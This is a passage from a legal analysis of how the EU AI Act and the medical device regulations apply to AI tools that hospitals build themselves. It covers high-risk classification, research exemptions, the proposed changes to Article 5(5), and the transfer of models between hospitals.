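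Article 27 also requires the hospital to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, which Agkatsev and colleagues take to include healthcare. The hospital must describe how it will use the system, who it could harm and how, and what staff will do if that happens. A triage model, for example, might give too low an urgency to patients who don't speak the local language well, because the nurse can record less about their complaint. The hospital can combine this assessment with the one that data protection law requires.

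Dennstädt and colleagues list the rights assessment among the duties for high-risk healthcare AI in general, including diagnostic imaging, but Article 27 requires it only for systems that are high-risk through Annex III. A hospital would therefore need the assessment for a triage model it built itself, but normally not for a CE-marked nodule detector it bought.

The hospital would also have less time than many vendors, because the duties under Annex III begin in December 2027, eight months before those for devices that are high-risk only under Article 6(1). A model already in service by then may be exempt only temporarily, even if it is unchanged. According to the European Commission's draft, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and these may well include public hospitals' systems. Few hospitals seem prepared for the Act. Dennstädt and colleagues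 cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready.

### Sorting patients by gait or heartbeat

A neurology department might film patients as they walk and train a model to sort them into early and advanced stages of Parkinson's disease. This can fall under point 1(b) of Annex III, which covers biometric categorisation (assigning people to categories based on their biometric data) by sensitive characteristics such as health. Under the AI Act, unlike under EU data protection law, data can be biometric even if they do not identify anyone.

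The European Commission's draft gives a nearly identical case as an example of a high-risk system: software that captures patients' gait, infers their health from it and assigns them to early or advanced stages of disease. The draft does not discuss whether this software is also a medical device. An in-house gait model therefore raises the same question about Article 6(2) as the triage model, but the draft has no paragraph that settles the overlap for gait models.

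If the gait model is high-risk, it could be harder to put into use than the triage model. For biometric systems, Article 43(1) allows internal control only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. Most of the standards were still in development in late 2026, so a hospital could need a notified body under the AI Act for a device that the MDR lets it use without one. Article 50 also requires deployers of biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it.

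It is unclear how far this category extends. The Commission also counts heartbeats and electrocardiograms (ECGs) as possible biometric data, and Osborne Clarke advises developers to analyse this category carefully if their tools use such signals to sort patients by disease stage or severity. On a literal reading, a model that sorts ECGs into normal and abnormal rhythms would be high-risk. The risk module that Belgian inspectors found in an intensive care unit in 2023 might also be high-risk if it uses AI, because it assigned patients to risk classes partly from their vital signs.

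There are good reasons to resist the literal reading. The Commission's only reference for ECGs as biometric data is a paper on recognising emotions, not diagnosing heart disease. And if an ECG counts because it records a physiological characteristic, a chest CT scan could count because it records a physical one. Most diagnostic AI would then be high-risk through Annex III, and the Article 6(1) test of whether a notified body must assess the device would hardly matter. However, the gait example is too specific to ignore, so a hospital with a gait model should prepare for the high-risk duties. A hospital with an ECG model could reasonably record the argument against the literal reading and wait for the final guidelines.

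### The exception in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk category even though its use appears in Annex III. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents or finding duplicates
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
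- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The provider judges for itself whether the exception applies, but must document its reasoning beforehand and register the system. The exception does not apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

In the European Commission's view, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than prepare for one. This weighs against any argument by a hospital that its triage model only prepares the nurse's decision. More fundamentally, the exception is never available to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health. A model that predicts how urgently someone needs care, or how advanced their disease is, does this.

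The exception can apply to software that organises facts without evaluating them. The Commission's example is a system that shows first responders where casualties are and their body temperatures. If the hospital added a feature that ranked the casualties, the exception would no longer apply.

Some other hospital software falls outside Annex III. The Commission excludes appointment scheduling and estimates of healing time for managing beds from the emergency category.

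### Where the research exemption stops

The German prototypes are probably exempt from the AI Act for now because they are still in development. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) distinguishes two exemptions. Article 2(6) covers finished systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A hospital that intends to treat patients with its tool can rely only on Article 2(8), which exempts development but not real-world testing.

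This causes a problem for the fourth step of EURAID, where Schönfelder and colleagues recommend silent trials. In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but clinicians do not see its output, which reveals errors before they can hurt anyone. But the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and Meszaros and colleagues conclude that a silent trial of a diagnostic system may qualify. Running the software on the ward only to check the hardware or data connection may still count as development.

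It is safer to treat a silent trial as real-world testing. Hospitals usually run a silent trial to find out how well the model performs its intended task on real patients, which is close to what the definition describes. A hospital could argue, with some force, that a triage model's purpose is to inform a nurse and that a silent model informs nobody.

This changes little for the nursing risk model, because it is not high-risk and the hospital would owe only the general duties. To test a triage model under Annex III, the hospital would need approval from the authorities and informed consent from patients, and the test would have a time limit. Obtaining consent is very difficult in an emergency department, where some patients arrive unconscious. MDCG adds that a clinical investigation of a high-risk device counts as real-world testing, and that device law's rules on such studies still apply.

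Once clinicians use the tool in routine care, neither exemption applies, even if the tool began as research. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a hospital research unit that develops a system for diagnosing lung cancer and then introduces it into ordinary practice. Schönfelder and colleagues suggest testing the nursing risk model in a controlled trial that compares wards with and without it. Nurses in that trial would act on the model's warnings, so the hospital would have to comply with the AI Act from the trial's first day, even if it still called the project research.

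## The proposal to loosen the exemption and what researchers and clinicians say of it

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023, 16 December 2025) would amend the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act together. As of December 2026 it is still a proposal, so hospitals have to comply with Article 5(5) as it stands, but the rules may change before a hospital finishes a model it starts building now.

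### What would change in Article 5(5)

| Subject | Rule in December 2026 | Proposal for the MDR | Proposal for the IVDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another legal entity | Not allowed | Allowed to another health institution, with a justification | Same as for the MDR |
| Equivalent product on the market | Hospital must justify building its own device (laboratories only from 31 December 2030) | Same duty, but up to ten years' further use if a suitable product appears | No such condition |
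| Documentation | Facility, process, design, performance and purpose (under the IVDR, normally class D only) | Enough for the authority to check Annex I | Same for class D, unless the institution is accredited to EN ISO 15189 |
| Public declaration | Required | Required | Required, but accreditation can replace the statement on Annex I |

The European Commission's text would let a hospital transfer a device to another health institution if this was in the "duly justified interest" of public health or of patients' health or safety. Preparing for or responding to a public health emergency would also be a valid ground. Both institutions would have to keep the device traceable, and the recipient would have to report incidents to the institution that made it. The text does not require the transfer to be free of charge or to stay within one member state.

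Under the proposed ten-year rule, a radiology department would still have to show at the outset that no equivalent product meets its patients' needs. But if it learned in March 2029 that a marketed product could meet them, it could go on making and using its own model until March 2039. The period begins when the hospital "becomes aware" of the product, so a hospital that stopped searching the market could delay the start. MDCG now advises hospitals to start moving to the new product but sets no deadline. The proposal would give them much more security, but also the first fixed limit.

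It is unclear how much a hospital could alter the model during those ten years. The right to continue covers "its device". Routine retraining on new scans is probably covered, but a new network with a new purpose would seem to be a different device that needs its own justification.

The proposal would remove the equivalence condition for laboratories. The condition does not apply until the end of 2030, so laboratories would never have to meet it if the proposal became law in this form before then. The proposal would also extend the exemption to laboratories that make tests only for clinical trials of medicines.

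Some of the proposal's smaller deletions matter for software. Under the MDR, hospitals would no longer have an express duty to make a device according to its documentation. An authority could still object to an outdated file, because the file would not show that the current version meets Annex I. Member states would also lose their express power to demand further information about in-house devices, so notification schemes in countries such as Ireland and Spain might need another legal basis. Member states could still restrict particular types of device and inspect hospitals.

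### Where Parliament and the Council stand

The European Parliament's public health committee began with a draft report by the MEP Oliver Schenk. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the report's amendments on in-house devices. One would have hospitals apply the requirements in Annex I of the MDR proportionately, and the other would remove the public declaration. If both became law, hospitals would have more room to depart from Annex I and would no longer have to tell the public when they did.

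The committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a summary from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. It is not clear whether the adopted text includes the two amendments on in-house devices, so hospitals should check it before planning around them.

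Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. The plenary does not appear to have voted by 5 December, and Parliament and the Council had not agreed on a final text by then. Freyer and colleagues think adoption is likely in 2027 or 2028.

### The case for loosening

The European Commission calls in-house devices essential where products on the market cannot meet patients' needs. It wants to keep the strict conditions "in principle" but to cut paperwork, promote clinical research on these devices and let more patients benefit from them. It says hospitals need the long transition for legal certainty. It proposes dropping the equivalence condition for laboratory tests so that hospitals can respond quickly to public health emergencies.

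These reasons are plausible, but the European Commission offers little evidence on how much the changes would help hospitals. It decided that an impact assessment was neither necessary nor appropriate. Its estimate of more than €3 billion in savings a year covers the whole reform, which mostly concerns commercial manufacturers and notified bodies.

The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM) reports in a June 2026 position paper, *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation*, that clinical institutions have developed promising devices but had to restrict them to research because they could not afford the expertise needed for full MDR compliance. It cites software that calculates radiation doses for patients treated with radioactive medicines as an example of the trouble with medical software generally. The association strongly welcomes the transfer of devices between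 institutions, which it expects to help joint European projects.

However, the proposal would not settle EANM's main objections, which are to the quality management system and post-market surveillance, because it keeps the quality system condition. The objection to surveillance is somewhat overstated, since in-house devices are already exempt from the MDR's formal surveillance system and the hospital only has to review clinical experience and correct problems.

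The proposal gives laboratory specialists more of what they want. EFLM, the European federation for laboratory medicine, says the key improvements include the end of the equivalence condition, easier transfer of devices and recognition of existing laboratory quality systems. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes one criticism of the equivalence condition, that a commercial product may exist but suit local needs poorly. This criticism applies equally to radiology.

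The ordinary route to a CE mark is also unlikely to become much easier for hospitals. The proposal would make class I the default for software, and manufacturers of class I devices usually need no notified body. But Freyer and colleagues expect class I software to remain rare, because the revised rule still puts most software that informs clinical decisions in class IIa or higher.

### The case for caution

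Freyer and colleagues agree that the changes would lower barriers, and that ten guaranteed years would give hospitals more reason to invest in developing their own tools, but they also see several gaps in the proposal. Their affiliations include TU Dresden, the law firm Axon Lawyers and Philips, which sells imaging systems and software to hospitals and could lose business if hospitals shared their own tools. But one of the five authors, Anett Schönfelder, also led the paper on EURAID, the framework for hospital-built AI, so the group is hardly hostile to hospitals building their own. Most of their objections can in any case be checked against the proposed text.

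Freyer and colleagues argue that the "patient health" ground barely limits transfer, because every medical device is supposed to serve patients' health. Supporters can reply that the hospital must justify the transfer and show the justification to the authority on request. They can add that the words "duly justified" would have no purpose if any device passed the test, and that courts usually avoid such readings. But nobody would check the justification beforehand, and a hospital can copy software to dozens of others in a day, long before an inspector asks about it.

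The equivalence condition may not restrict developers much either, because a hospital can add a feature to its software and then say that no product on the market is equivalent. Hospitals can already do this, but MDCG's guidance limits it by requiring clinically relevant reasons. For example, a nodule detector that merely produces a neater report would not meet a specific need of the patients. Transfer would make the problem more serious, because the same model could reach many hospitals on the basis of one hospital's weak justification.

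Freyer and colleagues also object that a hospital could use its AI for ten years after a commercial alternative appeared, without the notified body oversight that the alternative receives. Supporters could point out that the proposal also reduces oversight of commercial devices, since certificates would no longer expire after at most five years, and surveillance audits could take place every two years if there were no safety issues. The hospital would also still have to meet Annex I and review its clinical experience. Even so, ten years is long enough for changes in patients, clinical practice and scanners to make a static diagnostic model less accurate, and only the hospital would regularly check for this.

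The most serious concern is that vendors could use the exemption to get software to patients without doing a conformity assessment. A company would supply the software, and a hospital would put it into service under its own responsibility and quality system. The best reply is that Article 5(5) covers only devices made within health institutions, and in MDCG's view the same institution must make and use the device, so a vendor's finished product would not qualify. The case is harder when a hospital hires a company to do most of the development. If that hospital could then transfer the model to others, the company might reach a whole region through one customer. Freyer and colleagues recommend oversight in proportion to risk and real control by the institution. These requirements would address the case if legislators wrote them into the article.

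Critics also object that the draft report would remove the public declaration. Supporters' reply is weakest on this point, because the declaration is short and easy to publish. The proposal already removes authorities' express power to demand further information, and an authority can ask about a device only if it knows the device exists. Without the declaration, authorities might have to rely on inspections to find in-house AI.

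### If hospital A gives its model to hospital B

Suppose hospital A builds a nodule detector for children because no product on the market meets their needs. Hospital B, a separate legal entity in the same country, wants to use it for its own young patients. Under the current rules, A would lose the exemption if it gave the model to B, but the proposed text would let A keep it if A justified the transfer in the interest of patient health. No official guidance applies the AI Act to such a transfer, so the following answers are inferences from the two laws.

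Hospital A would remain the provider because it developed the model and put it into service under its own name. The AI Act's definition of putting into service also includes supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use. Hospital B would be a deployer because its radiologists would use the model under its authority. If B retrained the model on its own scans and ran the result under its own name, it would probably become the provider of a new system and the maker of a new in-house device under the MDR, with its own documentation.

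The model should stay outside Article 6(1) of the AI Act in both hospitals. It would still be a medical device, but Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices used only within "health institutions", in the plural, if they meet all the conditions. The proposal would make the transfer compatible with those conditions, so the MDR would still not require a notified body to assess the model. MDCG used the same reasoning in its 2025 answer on in-house devices, but at that time Article 5(5) prohibited transfer.

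If an authority rejected A's justification, the model would become high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 A would have a provider's duties and B a deployer's. B would be relying on another hospital's documents, so it should ask for A's justification and test results, and try the model on its own scans before using it on patients.

The proposed text leaves some practical questions open:

- **Whose patients count?** The equivalence condition refers to "the health institution" without saying which one. B should probably make its own justification, especially if it is in another country where vendors sell different products.
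- **Does B get ten years as well?** If A already knows of a suitable commercial product, B probably cannot start using A's model, because the text only allows a hospital to continue.
- **May A charge a fee?** EANM describes the proposed transfers as non-commercial, but the article does not say so. A large licensing business would still risk breaching the ban on industrial-scale manufacture, which the proposal keeps.

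The answer would be different for an emergency triage model, which is probably high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. If so, it would remain high-risk after the transfer. Hospital A would owe the full provider duties for a system running in hospital B's emergency department, and hospital B would need its own fundamental rights impact assessment if it is public or provides a public service.

### Why moving the MDR to Section B would change little

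The proposal would also move the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act would then no longer apply directly to high-risk medical devices. The European Commission wants to prevent overlapping requirements from stifling innovation. Parliament and the Council chose a different solution in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, but Freyer and colleagues note that the move remains possible in the MDR revision.

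The move would be a major change for vendors. A hospital whose device is already outside Article 6(1) would gain almost nothing, because it does not have the high-risk duties that the move would remove. Article 2(2) of the AI Act, which limits how the Act applies to products under Section B, covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). On a literal reading, the rules on AI literacy, prohibited practices and transparency would therefore still apply to a hospital's own nodule detector but not to a vendor's. The proposal's recital refers more broadly to AI-enabled devices, so this result may be unintended. The move would not help with a hospital-built triage model either, since Annex III would stay as it is.

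EANM accepts lighter rules for predictable, lower-risk AI, but warns that assessment under the MDR is not thorough enough for generative AI and that a full exemption from the AI Act's substantive rules could endanger patients and staff. However, a hospital-built generative device that meets Article 5(5) of the MDR and falls outside Annex III of the AI Act is already not subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and no notified body examines it. EANM's concern therefore applies at least as much to the in-house devices for which it wants lighter duties.

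The reform could still affect hospitals through the MDR. The European Commission has proposed giving itself the power to add requirements to the MDR's Annex I for emerging risks or technologies, and in-house devices must meet the relevant requirements in that annex. If the Commission used this power to require bias testing for all AI devices, hospitals would have to test their in-house devices. But if it limited the requirement to devices that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, in-house devices would again be excluded.
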